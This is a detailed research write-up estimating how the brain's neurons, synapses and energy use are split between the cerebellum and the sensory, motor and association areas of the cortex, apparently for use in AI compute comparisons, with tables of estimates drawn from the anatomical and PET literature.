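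Goriely is right about the total. Four men aged 50 and over can't establish an average for humanity, and they reveal little about how much healthy people differ. The nine brains together average about 76 billion neurons, but nobody chose them as a representative sample. Stereological studies have covered far more people, though only one region at a time. In 94 Danes, Pakkenberg and Gundersen found between 14.7 and 32 billion cortical neurons, averaging about 19 billion for women and 23 billion for men.

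Four brains are better evidence for the cerebellum's share of neurons, because the cerebellum has so many more than the cortex. Goriely's formula puts the average number of neurons at 58 to 80 billion in the cerebellum and 13 to 20 billion in the cortex. The cerebellum has 74% of the brain's neurons if we take its lowest figure and the cortex's highest, and 85% if we take its highest and the cortex's lowest. Individuals may fall outside that range. Someone with 32 billion cortical neurons and an average cerebellum would have 68% of their neurons in the cerebellum.

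A larger sample wouldn't help if the method itself were biased. One check is to apply both methods to the same animal. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* reports such a test on a chimpanzee's primary visual cortex. The fractionator and an automated version of it were used on one side of the brain and stereology on the other, and the results agreed. Walløe and colleagues, who work in a stereology laboratory, also accept that the fractionator can give reliable totals if the stain identifies the cells correctly.

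The two methods give very different neuron counts for whales. Stereologists had estimated 12.8 billion neurons in the cortex of a minke whale. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used the fractionator on another minke whale and found 3.2 billion. They suspect that the earlier study sampled too little tissue. They may well be right, since their figure is close to what would be expected from related land mammals, but a fourfold gap is a reason not to rely on either method alone.

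More recently, Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026) went back to identifying cells one at a time in *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*. They marked more than 13,000 cells in three-dimensional images of one area of the temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, from three people. About 30% were neurons, compared with about 40% across all the grey matter of the cortex in counts made with the fractionator. The difference could come from the area or the method, and the sample is too small to correct the total for the brain. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues write that precise knowledge of that total "remains elusive".

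### Infants and other species

The cerebellum comes to hold most of the brain's neurons only after birth. A newborn's cortex already has about 20 billion neurons, according to Walløe and colleagues, while the cerebellum has only about 12 billion granule cells at one month. By 10 or 11 months it has about 75 billion. The number of Purkinje cells hardly changes over the same period, so the number of granule cells per Purkinje cell rises from about 485 to 2,700.

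Among adults of the 28 mammal species that Herculano-Houzel reviewed in 2011, those with more neurons in the cortex also had more in the cerebellum. Mammals average about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one. The men in the 2009 study had 4.2, so humans are typical in this respect, even though the cortex takes up so much of the human brain's mass. A primate with a cortex and cerebellum as heavy as those men's would be expected to have 22 billion neurons in the cortex and 78 billion in the cerebellum, somewhat more than the men had in either.

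This steady ratio suggests that the cortex and cerebellum work closely together. Most of the cortex doesn't control muscles, so if the cerebellum dealt only with movement, it would be a little surprising for its number of neurons to rise in proportion to that of the whole cortex. But the correlation is weak evidence about what the cerebellum does, since the same developmental processes might control the growth of both regions.

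Some species don't fit this pattern. The African elephant has 39 neurons in its cerebellum for every one in the rest of its brain. In the minke whale, the cerebellum has 94% of the brain's neurons, or about 17 for each one in the cortex. The whale figures come from doubling the results for half of one animal's brain.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that the whale's extra cerebellar neurons may be related to communicating by infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. They link its lack of limbs to the very low density of neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum. If limb control were the reason for having so many cerebellar neurons, a whale should have relatively few, although it still has to coordinate a large body in water. The explanation suggested for the elephant, its specialised senses and trunk, also involves more than walking.

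### From neurons to synapses

To estimate how the synapses are divided, one can multiply the number of each type of neuron by the number of inputs it receives. The cerebellum's synapses are mostly on granule cells and Purkinje cells, so

$$S_{cerebellum} \approx N_{granule} \times s_{granule} + N_{Purkinje} \times s_{Purkinje}$$

$$S_{cortex} \approx N_{cortex} \times s_{cortex}$$

where $N$ is a number of cells and $s$ is the average number of inputs to each. Some calculations halve the product of neurons and synapses. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, for example, does so because every synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise count twice. Here $s$ covers only the synapses where a cell receives signals, so each synapse appears once.

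The counts above give 28 million Purkinje cells and 16.3 billion cortical neurons. They also give 69 billion granule cells, since these make up nearly all of the cerebellum's neurons. The number of inputs per cell is less certain. The usual textbook figures are about four for a granule cell and up to 200,000 for a Purkinje cell. A common figure for a cortical neuron is about 7,000, which is within Carlsmith's range of 1,000 to 10,000 for the average neuron.

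With these figures, the granule cells have 0.28 trillion inputs and the Purkinje cells have 5.6 trillion, for a total of 5.9 trillion in the cerebellum, compared with 114 trillion in the cortex. The cerebellum therefore has about 5% of the two regions' synapses but 81% of their neurons.

The total of 120 trillion synapses is close to the 100 trillion that Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) gives for the whole brain, and near the bottom of Carlsmith's range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It implies an average of about 1,400 inputs per neuron, which is low because most neurons are granule cells with only four.

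The cerebellum's share depends mainly on how many inputs each Purkinje cell and each cortical neuron receives, and both numbers are uncertain. The best-known counts for Purkinje cells come from rats. Human Purkinje cells are larger and more branched, so 200,000 inputs per cell may be too low. The table below gives low, central and high estimates of the cerebellum's share. The high estimate assumes a million inputs per Purkinje cell and uses a later stereological count of 109 billion granule cells, reported by Walløe and colleagues.

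| | Low share | Central estimate | High share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granule cells × inputs | 69 billion × 3 | 69 billion × 4 | 109 billion × 5 |
| Purkinje cells × inputs | 28 million × 100,000 | 28 million × 200,000 | 28 million × 1,000,000 |
| Cortical neurons × inputs | 16.3 billion × 10,000 | 16.3 billion × 7,000 | 16.3 billion × 5,000 |
| Synapses in the cerebellum | 3 trillion | 5.9 trillion | 28.5 trillion |
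| Synapses in the cortex | 163 trillion | 114 trillion | 82 trillion |
| Cerebellum's share | 2% | 5% | 26% |

The cerebellum's share of synapses can be higher only if cortical neurons have very few inputs. If they had 1,000 each, the high estimate of 28.5 trillion synapses in the cerebellum would be 64% of the total for the two regions. But that total would be only 45 trillion, less than half of the lowest usual estimate for the whole brain. If the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the cerebellum has less than 30% of them, even at the high estimate.

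The calculation leaves out the cerebellum's small inhibitory neurons, which receive signals from granule cells and dampen the activity of other cells. If there were ten of them for each Purkinje cell, each with 5,000 inputs, they would add 1.4 trillion synapses and raise the central estimate of the cerebellum's share from 5% to 6%. Including the rest of the brain would lower that share slightly.

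The dispute over whether the brain has 86 billion neurons barely affects this result. Replacing 69 billion granule cells with 109 billion adds only 0.16 trillion synapses, because each cell has so few inputs. In the central estimate, about 95% of the cerebellum's synapses are on Purkinje cells, which make up 0.04% of its neurons. The fractionator's stain does not label them. A careful count of the inputs to human Purkinje cells would therefore reduce the uncertainty far more than another count of the brain's neurons.

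## How the cerebral cortex is divided

About half of the human cerebral cortex, by surface area, is sensory or motor. More than half of that sensory and motor area is visual, while motor cortex makes up only about 7% of the whole cortex. These figures come largely from one atlas and depend on how much of the cortex counts as visual.

The cortex has most of the brain's synapses, so how it is divided matters for compute estimates. If cortical synapses are spread evenly over the surface, motor cortex alone has about 8 trillion, more than the central estimate for the whole cerebellum.

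### How anatomists draw an area

*Parcellating Cerebral Cortex* (Van Essen and Glasser, 2018) defines a cortical area as a region that differs reliably from its neighbours in at least one of four ways: its function, its microscopic structure, its connections, or the map it contains of the body or the outside world. Primary visual cortex, or V1, differs in all four. Many of its neurons respond to edges at particular angles. It has a distinctive band of insulated fibres, visible under a microscope. It receives signals from the part of the thalamus that relays input from the eyes. It also contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring points in V1.

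Most areas are harder to outline. Korbinian Brodmann identified 47 in 1909 from the size, density and layering of cell bodies. Constantin von Economo and Georg Koskinas counted 107 in 1925. Cécile and Oskar Vogt arrived at about 200 by looking at myelin, the fatty insulation around axons. They all judged the borders by eye, and many borders are subtle.

In *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*, Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016) used all four kinds of evidence in living people. They used MRI scans of 210 healthy young adults to map the cortex's thickness and myelin content, and its activity during seven tasks, which included listening to stories and moving the tongue, hands and feet. They inferred connections indirectly, from which regions' activity rose and fell together while people lay at rest. The same resting data revealed maps of the visual field.

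After aligning the brains, the researchers calculated how steeply each measurement changed across the surface. A border between two areas should appear as a ridge of steep change. In nearly all cases, two neuroanatomists accepted a border only if ridges from at least two independent maps coincided and a similar border appeared in the other hemisphere. An algorithm then adjusted the border's exact path.

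Area 55b, for example, is a small strip just in front of the motor cortex. It has little myelin, while the areas on three sides of it have more. It responds strongly to stories, and its resting activity rises and falls with that of other language areas. The areas directly above and below it help control the eyes, and their resting activity rises and falls with that of a different set of regions. Maps of myelin, task responses and resting activity therefore all change sharply at its edges.

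The resulting map divides each hemisphere into 180 areas. Earlier anatomists had described 83 of these, and the other 97 were new. In a separate group of 210 people, 96% of the borders again separated regions that differed strongly in at least two kinds of measurement. Glasser and colleagues think 180 is probably a minimum, because some of their areas look like clusters of smaller ones.

A map of cortical areas doesn't by itself show which are sensory, motor or associative. Glasser and colleagues coloured each area by how closely its resting activity followed that of three groups of early areas: visual, auditory, and those for touch and movement. Many areas followed more than one group. Judging by eye, they concluded that the regions that mainly serve one of these functions take up less than half of the cortex.

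### Shares of the surface

The percentages for each sense come from *Organization of Visual Areas in Macaque and Human Cerebral Cortex* (Van Essen, 2003). Van Essen plotted the results of published brain-imaging studies on a computer model of one person's right hemisphere, which had 950 square centimetres of cortex, and estimated which regions were predominantly visual, auditory and so on. For the macaque, a monkey whose cortex researchers know in much more detail, he took the borders between regions from an earlier survey of anatomical and physiological work.

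| | Human share | Macaque share | Human area as a multiple of macaque area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 27% | 52% | 5 |
| Hearing | 8% | 3% | 26 |
| Touch and body position | 7% | 10% | 7 |
| Movement | 7% | 8% | 9 |
| Everything else | 51% | 25% | 20 |

The last column uses Van Essen and Glasser's figure of 96 square centimetres for a macaque hemisphere. Another 1% of the macaque's cortex serves smell.

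Van Essen's rule defines visual cortex broadly. It includes the parts of the temporal lobe that respond to faces, houses and objects, and parts of the parietal lobe (towards the top and back of the head) that are active when people shift their attention or move their eyes to a target. In the macaque it also includes two areas in the frontal lobe, one of which controls eye movements. The border between touch and movement runs near the bottom of the central sulcus, the groove that separates the frontal lobe from the parietal lobe. The border between touch and hearing lies near the bottom of the groove above the temporal lobe. "Everything else" includes cortex for language, emotion, planning and reasoning, so it corresponds roughly to association cortex.

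Van Essen calls the human assignments provisional, and they describe a single hemisphere. The estimate for vision, at least, has some support from *Connectivity reveals homology between the visual systems*, which cites a range of 20% to 30% for humans and about 50% for macaques.

The 27% figure might also be too low. Van Essen stretched a map of the macaque cortex to fit the human cortex, using landmarks the two species share. The macaque's areas for recognising shapes and patterns landed well in front of any region then known to be visual in people. Human visual cortex may extend further forward than researchers had realised, or the human versions of these areas may lie within the region already counted as visual, in which case 27% could still be right.

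Humans have about five times as much visual cortex as macaques, but it makes up a smaller share of the human cortex because association cortex is about 20 times as large. The figure of 26 times for auditory cortex looks suspiciously high and may partly reflect the different evidence used for the two maps. Measured by area, Moravec's picture of huge sensory and motor regions under a thin layer of reasoning fits the macaque cortex better than the human one, although association cortex does much besides reasoning.

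Motor cortex is a small part of the cortex in other primates too, but not in all mammals. *Establishing neuroanatomical correspondences across mouse and marmoset brain structures* gives shares of cortical volume for a mouse and for a marmoset, a small monkey. Movement and touch together take up 47% of the mouse's cortex and 12% of the marmoset's, while vision takes up 11% of the mouse's and 38% of the marmoset's. An estimate of the compute needed to control a body would therefore depend heavily on which animal's brain it was based on.

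### Looking for maps

Sereno, Sood and Huang (2022), in *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High*, used a stricter test, counting a region as sensory or motor cortex only if it contained an orderly map of the visual field, of sound frequencies or of the body. People in a scanner watched a wedge rotate around the centre of a screen, listened to sounds that swept up or down in pitch, and moved one body part after another from face to foot. In a region with a map, the response moves across the cortical surface as the stimulus or the moving body part changes.

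Sereno and colleagues found 117 such regions in each hemisphere, of which 57 were visual, 34 auditory, 20 for touch and 6 for movement. Together they cover 47% of the cortex. The researchers may have missed some regions, since they didn't stimulate the whole body and very small ones are hard to see in a scanner.

The total happens to be close to the 49% that Van Essen's sensory and motor shares add up to, but the two estimates cover somewhat different parts of the cortex. Sereno and colleagues include several frontal regions because these contain maps, among them parts of the prefrontal cortex that most researchers would class as association cortex. They leave out any visual region that has no detectable map.

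Three experiments tested whether regions with maps are active during thought. In the first, people imagined finding their way through familiar places. In the second, they read paragraphs, and for comparison moved their eyes in the same way over Hindi characters they couldn't read. In the third, they followed a story told in pictures, and for comparison looked at scrambled versions of the pictures. When the activity that the comparison task also produced was subtracted, well over half of what remained was in visual and auditory regions with maps.

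These results are evidence against treating sensory cortex as separate from thinking and unnecessary for it. They don't show that thinking depends on sensory cortex, because brain scans don't measure whether people could do the task without that activity. The activity overlapped less with regions for touch and movement. Sereno and colleagues say this may be because people in a scanner hardly move, but those regions may also contribute less to such tasks.

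### Counting only the primary areas

V1 covers 21 square centimetres of Van Essen's human hemisphere, or 2.2% of it. If only V1 counts as visual and the later visual areas count as associative, the visual share falls from 27% to 2.2% and the associative share rises from 51% to 76%, with hearing, touch and movement unchanged. Restricting those three categories to their primary areas as well would raise the associative share further.

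Shares differ even more between species under the narrow definition. V1 is 13% of the cortex in Van Essen's macaque atlas, six times the human share. *Cortical adaptation of the night monkey to a nocturnal niche environment* reports 11.7% in macaques, 18.8% in night monkeys and 20.4% in marmosets.

The broad definition is more useful for estimating compute. A later visual area that recognises faces is still doing vision, as is a model that labels photographs. Under the narrow definition, most of the brain's visual processing would count as thought. A vision model would also be compared with V1 alone, which would make the brain-equivalent estimate about 12 times too high.

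The parts of the cortex that cognitive work might not need, those for touch and movement, cover about 14% of the surface between them.

### From area to neurons

Converting cortical area into neuron counts requires knowing how neuron density varies across the cortex. *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* describes a 2010 study by Collins and colleagues, who cut the whole cortex of four primate species into small pieces and counted the cells in each. The pattern was similar in all four species, with the highest density in V1. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* reports that, in seven primate species, density generally rises towards the back of the brain, where the visual areas are. In the four New World monkey species whose cell bodies were also measured, the cell bodies tended to be larger towards the front.

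The primary visual cortex (V1) has extra neurons because its layer 4 is unusually thick. Most of the cortex has six layers, and layer 4 is the main one that receives signals from the thalamus. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reports that early studies counted 80 to 120 neurons in a column of cortex 30 micrometres wide almost everywhere they looked, but about 270 in V1. Later work found that the count varies more across the rest of the cortex, so the ratio between V1 and other areas is only approximate.

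If V1 makes up a fraction $a$ of the surface and has $d$ times as many neurons per square centimetre as the rest of the cortex, its share of the neurons is

$$\frac{a \times d}{a \times d + (1 - a)}$$

In the early counts, $d$ is between 2.3 and 3.4. With $a$ = 0.022, V1 has 5% to 7% of the human cortex's neurons, or about a billion of the 16 billion. The effect is much larger in the macaque, where V1 covers a larger share of the surface, 11.7%. Because V1 is thin, it has only 10.3% of the volume, but with $d$ at 2.7 it has about 26% of the neurons.

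V1's neurons also seem to have fewer inputs each. *The large numbers of minicolumns* reports that in macaques and marmosets, one common type of neuron has smaller, simpler dendrites in V1 than in later visual areas, and fewer spines, the tiny bumps where most excitatory inputs arrive. The later areas have progressively larger neurons with more inputs. V1's share of the synapses is therefore probably lower than its share of the neurons, as with the cerebellum, though to a much smaller degree.

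There is less evidence from humans. For *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (2013), Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues cut the right hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman from front to back into 101 slices, each two millimetres thick. They separated the grey matter from the white matter and counted the neurons with the isotropic fractionator. The number of neurons in a slice had one consistent relationship to its volume of grey matter in the occipital cortex, at the back of the head, and a different one in the rest of the cortex.

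This supports adjusting the visual share separately when converting area into neurons. But Ribeiro and colleagues counted neurons by slice instead of by functional area, because they couldn't reliably see most areas' borders in the tissue. A slice through the middle of the brain can include touch, movement, hearing and association cortex, so their counts can't give each function's share of neurons. The counts also come from only one hemisphere, so they can't show how much people differ.

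Motor cortex probably has fewer neurons than its area suggests. It lies in the front half of the brain, where neurons are less densely packed, and has some very large neurons that send fibres down the spinal cord. The largest are in the parts that control the legs, since their fibres have the furthest to go.

### The size of the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex is the part of association cortex that people most often connect with planning and reasoning. Ribeiro and colleagues trace the idea that it is exceptionally large in humans to Brodmann, who estimated that it makes up 29% of the cortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus macaques.

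Mariana Gabi, who co-authored the 2013 study, and her colleagues reached a very different result in 2016. They counted neurons in humans and several other primates and found that the prefrontal region held about 8% of the cortex's neurons in every species. They argue that the human prefrontal cortex is special because of how many neurons it has, rather than the share of the cortex it takes up.

Chad Donahue and colleagues, including Van Essen and Glasser, disagreed in 2018. They measured the prefrontal share of the cortex's grey matter in MRI scans of many humans, chimpanzees and macaques, and found that it is up to 1.9 times as large in humans as in macaques, and up to 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees. The ratios from Brodmann's figures are larger, at 2.5 and 1.7.

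Much of the disagreement is about where the prefrontal cortex ends. Gabi and colleagues counted everything in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, as prefrontal. Ribeiro and colleagues had used the same rule, which covered the first 17 of their 101 slices. Researchers can apply this rule consistently because the corpus callosum is easy to find in any primate, but some prefrontal areas extend behind the boundary. Donahue and colleagues instead drew the region from maps of cell structure and function, and found that the rule leaves out a substantial part of it, especially in humans. Leaving out more of the prefrontal cortex in humans than in macaques could hide a real difference between the two species.

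The two groups also measured different things. If a region has a low density of neurons, its share of the grey matter can grow more than its share of neurons. A prefrontal share larger than a macaque's could also be normal for a primate with a brain as large as a human's. Ribeiro and colleagues cite MRI studies in which the whole human frontal lobe, including motor cortex, is about the size expected from the trend among other large primates.

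Donahue's criticism of the landmark seems right, so 8% is probably too low for the prefrontal share of human cortical neurons. Brodmann's 29% is probably too high as a share of neurons, because neurons are less densely packed at the front. Of the cortex's 16.3 billion neurons, 8% would be 1.3 billion and 29% would be 4.7 billion. For AI, the size of the human share matters more than whether it is exceptional among primates. Even if the prefrontal share is low, association cortex wouldn't be small, because it also includes large parts of the parietal and temporal lobes.

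The prefrontal cortex may also be unusual in how its neurons connect. Ribeiro and colleagues infer that a larger fraction of neurons there than elsewhere in the cortex send fibres through the white matter, and that these fibres are thinner on average. If so, a prefrontal neuron is more likely than most to communicate with distant regions. Shares of neurons or area don't measure this difference, which could matter for a computer, where moving data is often the bottleneck.

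### Why the borders are uncertain

Anatomists disagree about borders even in the macaque, where they can use invasive methods. Van Essen compared ten maps of its visual cortex. The maps divided the lower part of the temporal lobe into between four and ten subdivisions, and some were incompatible. Estimates of the total number of visual areas ranged from about two dozen to more than three dozen.

Most of this disagreement doesn't affect the shares, because splitting a visual area in two leaves the amount of visual cortex unchanged. The shares do depend on where visual cortex ends and non-visual cortex begins, and that change is often gradual. Van Essen blended the colours on his maps where functions overlap. Glasser and colleagues found that the resting activity of some areas, including the motion-detecting area MT, correlated with both the visual regions and the regions for touch and movement.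 Counting all of such an area as visual could overstate the visual share, since part of what it does may belong to another category.

The layout of cortical areas also varies between people. Glasser and colleagues found the usual arrangement around area 55b in the left hemispheres of 89% of their first group. In another 4% the area had shifted upwards, and in 6% the eye-movement areas split it in two. Even well-defined areas can vary in size. V1 and MT, for example, can be twice as large in one macaque as in another. An average map therefore gives only a rough idea of the shares in any one person.

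*A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* compares the 180-area map with one that Rudolf Nieuwenhuys and Cees Broere built from the Vogt school's older studies of myelin.

In 2023 Evan Gordon and colleagues reported that the motor cortex has regions between its foot, hand and mouth zones that don't specialise in any one of them. Textbooks traditionally show the motor cortex as a continuous strip that controls the body in order, from the feet at the top of the brain to the face lower down at the side. The team scanned a few people for many hours each and confirmed the pattern in three large collections of brain scans. The regions they found are connected to each other and to a network involved in controlling actions, arousal and pain. These regions become active when people plan coordinated movements or move their trunk.

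Sereno and colleagues had also found unexpected functions there. A small region in the central sulcus, between the hand and foot zones, responded to sound and had its own map of frequencies. Two more regions, near where the hand and face zones meet, responded to both sound and movement, and one also responded to vision.

"Planning" in Gordon's results means preparing to move, which a system without a body needs no more than movement itself, so the results don't imply that the motor strip helps with programming or mathematics. Even if half of the motor cortex belonged with association cortex, only 3.5% of the whole cortex would change category. Where the outer border of visual cortex is drawn matters more, because estimates of its share differ by 10 percentage points.

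### The range of shares

The table below gives low and high estimates for each category as a percentage of the cortex. For area, vision takes up 20% to 30%, the shares for the other senses and motor cortex come from Van Essen, and association cortex is the rest.

The neuron figures come from two scenarios. One uses the smallest estimate of the area of visual cortex and assumes that only V1 is denser than average, by a factor of 2.3. The other uses the largest estimate, makes V1 3.4 times as dense as association cortex and the rest of visual cortex 1.5 times as dense, and halves the density of motor cortex. The factors of 1.5 and one half are guesses. Evidence from other primates supports their direction, but nobody has counted the neurons in each of these human regions separately.

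| | Area, low | Area, high | Neurons, low | Neurons, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 20% | 30% | 22% | 42% |
| Hearing | 8% | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| Touch | 7% | 7% | 6% | 7% |
| Movement | 7% | 7% | 3% | 7% |
| Association | 48% | 58% | 42% | 56% |
| Touch and movement together | 14% | 14% | 9% | 14% |

The low and high areas for hearing, touch and movement match only because each has a single estimate. If the true areas for touch and movement were both 50% smaller or both 50% larger than Van Essen's figures, together they would cover 7% or 21% of the cortex.

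## Where the energy goes

The cerebellum uses about a tenth of the brain's energy, which is close to its share of the brain's mass but far below its share of the neurons. Motor cortex uses perhaps another 5% or 6%. Both estimates combine measurements in rats with scans of people. The cerebellum's true share could be anywhere from 6% to 18%.

### Counting ions

Cells run on ATP, a molecule that brain cells make mostly by burning glucose with oxygen. Neurons spend most of their signalling energy pumping out sodium ions, which are charged atoms. Sodium flows in during every spike and every excitatory signal a neuron receives, and a little leaks in even when the neuron is silent. Researchers can therefore calculate how much ATP the pumps need from the number of ions that enter. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) did this for the cerebral cortex and the cerebellar cortex of rats in *Updated energy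 budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*.

For a single spike, the calculation is

$$A = \frac{\varphi \, C \, \Delta V}{3e}$$

Here $C$ is the capacitance of the cell's membrane (the charge it stores per volt), $\Delta V$ is the change in voltage during the spike, and $e$ is the charge on one sodium ion. Dividing by three gives the number of ATP molecules, because the pump removes three sodium ions for each ATP molecule it uses. The factor $\varphi$ accounts for the sodium that enters beyond what the voltage change alone would require, because potassium starts to leave the cell while sodium is still entering.

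If a neuron has a capacitance of half a nanofarad, at least 310 million sodium ions must enter to change its voltage by 100 millivolts. If the actual number is 1.24 times this minimum ($\varphi$ = 1.24), the spike uses about 130 million ATP molecules. Earlier budgets set $\varphi$ at 4, a figure from the squid giant axon, which would raise the total to about 420 million.

Synapses get similar treatment. Researchers measure the current that flows through the receptors on the receiving side and convert it to ATP. They then add the cost of releasing and recycling the chemical transmitter. The energy used by a gram of tissue is

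$$E = \sum_k n_k \,(R_k + f_k A_k + g_k B_k) + H$$

where $n_k$ is the number of cells of type $k$ in the gram, $R_k$ is the cost of keeping one of them at its resting voltage, $f_k$ is its firing rate and $A_k$ is the cost of a spike. Signals reach its synapses at a total rate of $g_k$ and cost $B_k$ each. $H$ is upkeep, such as replacing proteins and moving material around the cell.

Howarth and colleagues replaced the squid factor with values from mammals: 1.24 for neurons in the cerebral cortex, 2 for Purkinje cells and 1.04 for granule cells. This reduced their estimate of signalling energy by 32% in the cerebral cortex and 22% in the cerebellar cortex. The table gives the new results in micromoles of ATP per gram per minute.

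| | Cerebral cortex | Cerebellar cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling energy | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| Share spent on receptors at synapses | 50% | 22% |
| Share spent on spikes | 21% | 17% |
| Share spent on resting voltage | 20% | 54% |
| Share spent on releasing and recycling transmitter | 9% | 7% |
| Total if upkeep is 25% of all energy | 27.2 | 17.1 |
| Total if upkeep is 50% of all energy | 40.7 | 25.6 |
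| Total measured in rats | 33 to 50 | 20.5 |

Granule cells account for most of the difference between the two columns. Each has few inputs but an axon about 4.5 millimetres long, and keeping that axon at its resting voltage takes most of the cell's signalling energy. Their spikes use little energy. *Beyond synaptic plasticity*, a paper on how the cerebellum controls walking, points out that their axons are about as thin as an axon can be and still carry a signal, so each spike moves few ions. It also suggests that only a small percentage of granule cells may be active at once.

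Several inputs to the budget are guesses. Nobody had a good measurement of how often granule cells fire, so Howarth and colleagues assumed three times a second. Doubling that rate would add 17% to the cerebellum's signalling energy. They assumed that cortical neurons fire four times a second, well above Carlsmith's range for the human brain, and treated them all as excitatory, although about 10% are not. They also assumed that 85% of the synapses from granule cells to Purkinje cells are silent. If none were silent, the cerebellar figure would rise from 12.8 to 17.6.

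A granule cell's axon must leak less sodium per unit of membrane than its cell body. If it leaked as much, signalling alone would need 44.9 micromoles, more than twice what the whole tissue uses. The energy used by synapses is harder to check. A more recent review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, agrees that older budgets overestimated the energy used by spikes, but suggests that they may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the sacs that hold transmitter.

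### Measuring energy use in living people

Positron emission tomography (PET) can show where glucose goes in a living human brain. Researchers inject a volunteer with a slightly altered, radioactive form of glucose. Cells take it up as they would ordinary glucose and carry out the first step of breaking it down, but can't go any further, so it stays trapped inside them. The scanner detects the radiation and shows how much each region has taken up. Researchers also measure the radioactive glucose in the blood, which lets them convert the image into micromoles of glucose used per gram of brain tissue per minute.

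*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts the yield at 30 to 32 ATP molecules for each glucose molecule that a cell burns completely. The trapped tracer can't show whether the cell burned the glucose completely, so researchers also measure oxygen use with a second tracer, radioactive oxygen. Burning one molecule of glucose takes six molecules of oxygen, so an oxygen-to-glucose ratio below six means that some of the glucose wasn't completely burned. *Quantitative positron emission tomography reveals regional differences in aerobic glycolysis* (Blazey, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical ratio of 5.5 for the whole brain of a young adult, which implies that about a tenth of the glucose isn't burned with oxygen. That glucose yields little ATP and may supply material for building synapses.

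Human tissue uses much less energy per gram than rat tissue. *An energy costly architecture of neuromodulators for human brain evolution and cognition* (Castrillon, Epp and colleagues, 2023) reports that the cortex used an average of 0.314 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute in scans of 30 healthy people. At 31 ATP per glucose, that is at most 9.7 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, about a third of the lowest total in the rat budget. The rat figures therefore can't be used as absolute values for people.

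The ratio between the two regions may still carry over. In Herculano-Houzel's comparison of six species, *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, glucose use scales with mass to the power 0.850 in the cortex and 0.844 in the cerebellum. Energy use per gram therefore falls at almost the same rate in both regions as they get larger.

### The cerebellum's share of energy

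A region's share of the brain's energy is its mass times its energy use per gram, divided by the brain's total energy use. In the rat energy budget, a gram of cerebellar cortex uses 63% as much energy as a gram of cerebral cortex.

A separate rate for white matter is necessary because it uses much less energy than grey matter and makes up about half of the 1,233 grams that Azevedo and colleagues weighed as cortex. *Metabolic Aspects of Neuron-Oligodendrocyte-Astrocyte Interactions* gives 0.3 to 0.4 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute for white matter and 1 to 1.6 for cortex, so 0.3 times the grey matter rate is a reasonable middle value. The figure of 0.6 for the rest of the brain, which mixes grey and white matter, is a guess.

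| Tissue | Mass | Energy per gram (grey matter of the cortex = 1) | Mass × energy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter of the cortex | 617 g | 1 | 617 | 64% |
| White matter under the cortex | 616 g | 0.3 | 185 | 19% |
| Cerebellum | 154 g | 0.63 | 97 | 10% |
| Rest of the brain | 118 g | 0.6 | 71 | 7% |

Applying the grey matter rate to all 1,233 grams, including the white matter, would lower the cerebellum's share to 7%. The table slightly overstates that share because it treats the whole cerebellum as cortex, when some of it is white matter. If a fifth were white matter, the share would be 9%.

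Other reasonable inputs give between 6% and 12%. The low end uses rates measured in rats, whose cerebellar tissue uses as little as 0.41 times the energy of cerebral cortex. The high end uses a different method, based on an enzyme that cells need to burn glucose. That method gives an 8- to 12-fold difference between grey and white matter instead of roughly threefold.

A separate estimate from Herculano-Houzel's data puts the cerebellum's share of the brain's glucose use at 13%. Across species, the average cerebellar neuron uses 0.87 × 10^-9 micromoles of glucose a minute, so the human cerebellum's 69 billion neurons would use 60 of the roughly 468 micromoles the whole brain uses each minute. The average varies between species, and one standard deviation either way gives 7% to 18%. The same method gives 240 micromoles a minute for the human cortex's grey matter. That would leave 168 for white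 matter and the rest of the brain, or about 0.23 per gram, which is more than half the rate for the cortex's grey matter. White matter usually uses less than that, so at least one of these numbers is probably somewhat off.

Scans of people also show that the cerebellum uses energy at a low rate. Shokri-Kojori, Tomasi and colleagues scanned 28 healthy people for *Correspondence between cerebral glucose metabolism and BOLD reveals relative power and cost* (2019) and sorted the brain into four groups of regions by glucose use and local activity. The group made up mainly of the cerebellum and limbic regions (involved in emotion and memory) used the least glucose.

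Glucose figures probably slightly understate the cerebellum's share of ATP production, because it burns nearly all its glucose with oxygen. Blazey and colleagues found an oxygen-to-glucose ratio of 5.7 in its upper part, after correcting for how the cerebellum handles the tracer, and 5.2 in the rest of the grey matter. If ATP production is proportional to oxygen use, a 13% share of glucose corresponds to a 14% share of ATP.

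Carlsmith is therefore a little too confident in inferring that the cerebellum uses less than 10% of the brain's energy. But even 18% of the energy is far below the cerebellum's 80% share of the neurons.

### Energy per neuron

The cerebellum has 80% of the brain's neurons but uses a tenth of its energy, so each cerebellar neuron must use very little. Herculano-Houzel's averages are 1.50 × 10^-8 micromoles of glucose a minute for a cortical neuron and 0.87 × 10^-9 for a cerebellar one, a ratio of 17. The masses and rates in the table above give a ratio of 27 for humans. Both methods divide a region's entire energy use by its number of neurons, so the figure for each neuron includes energy used by the glia that support it.

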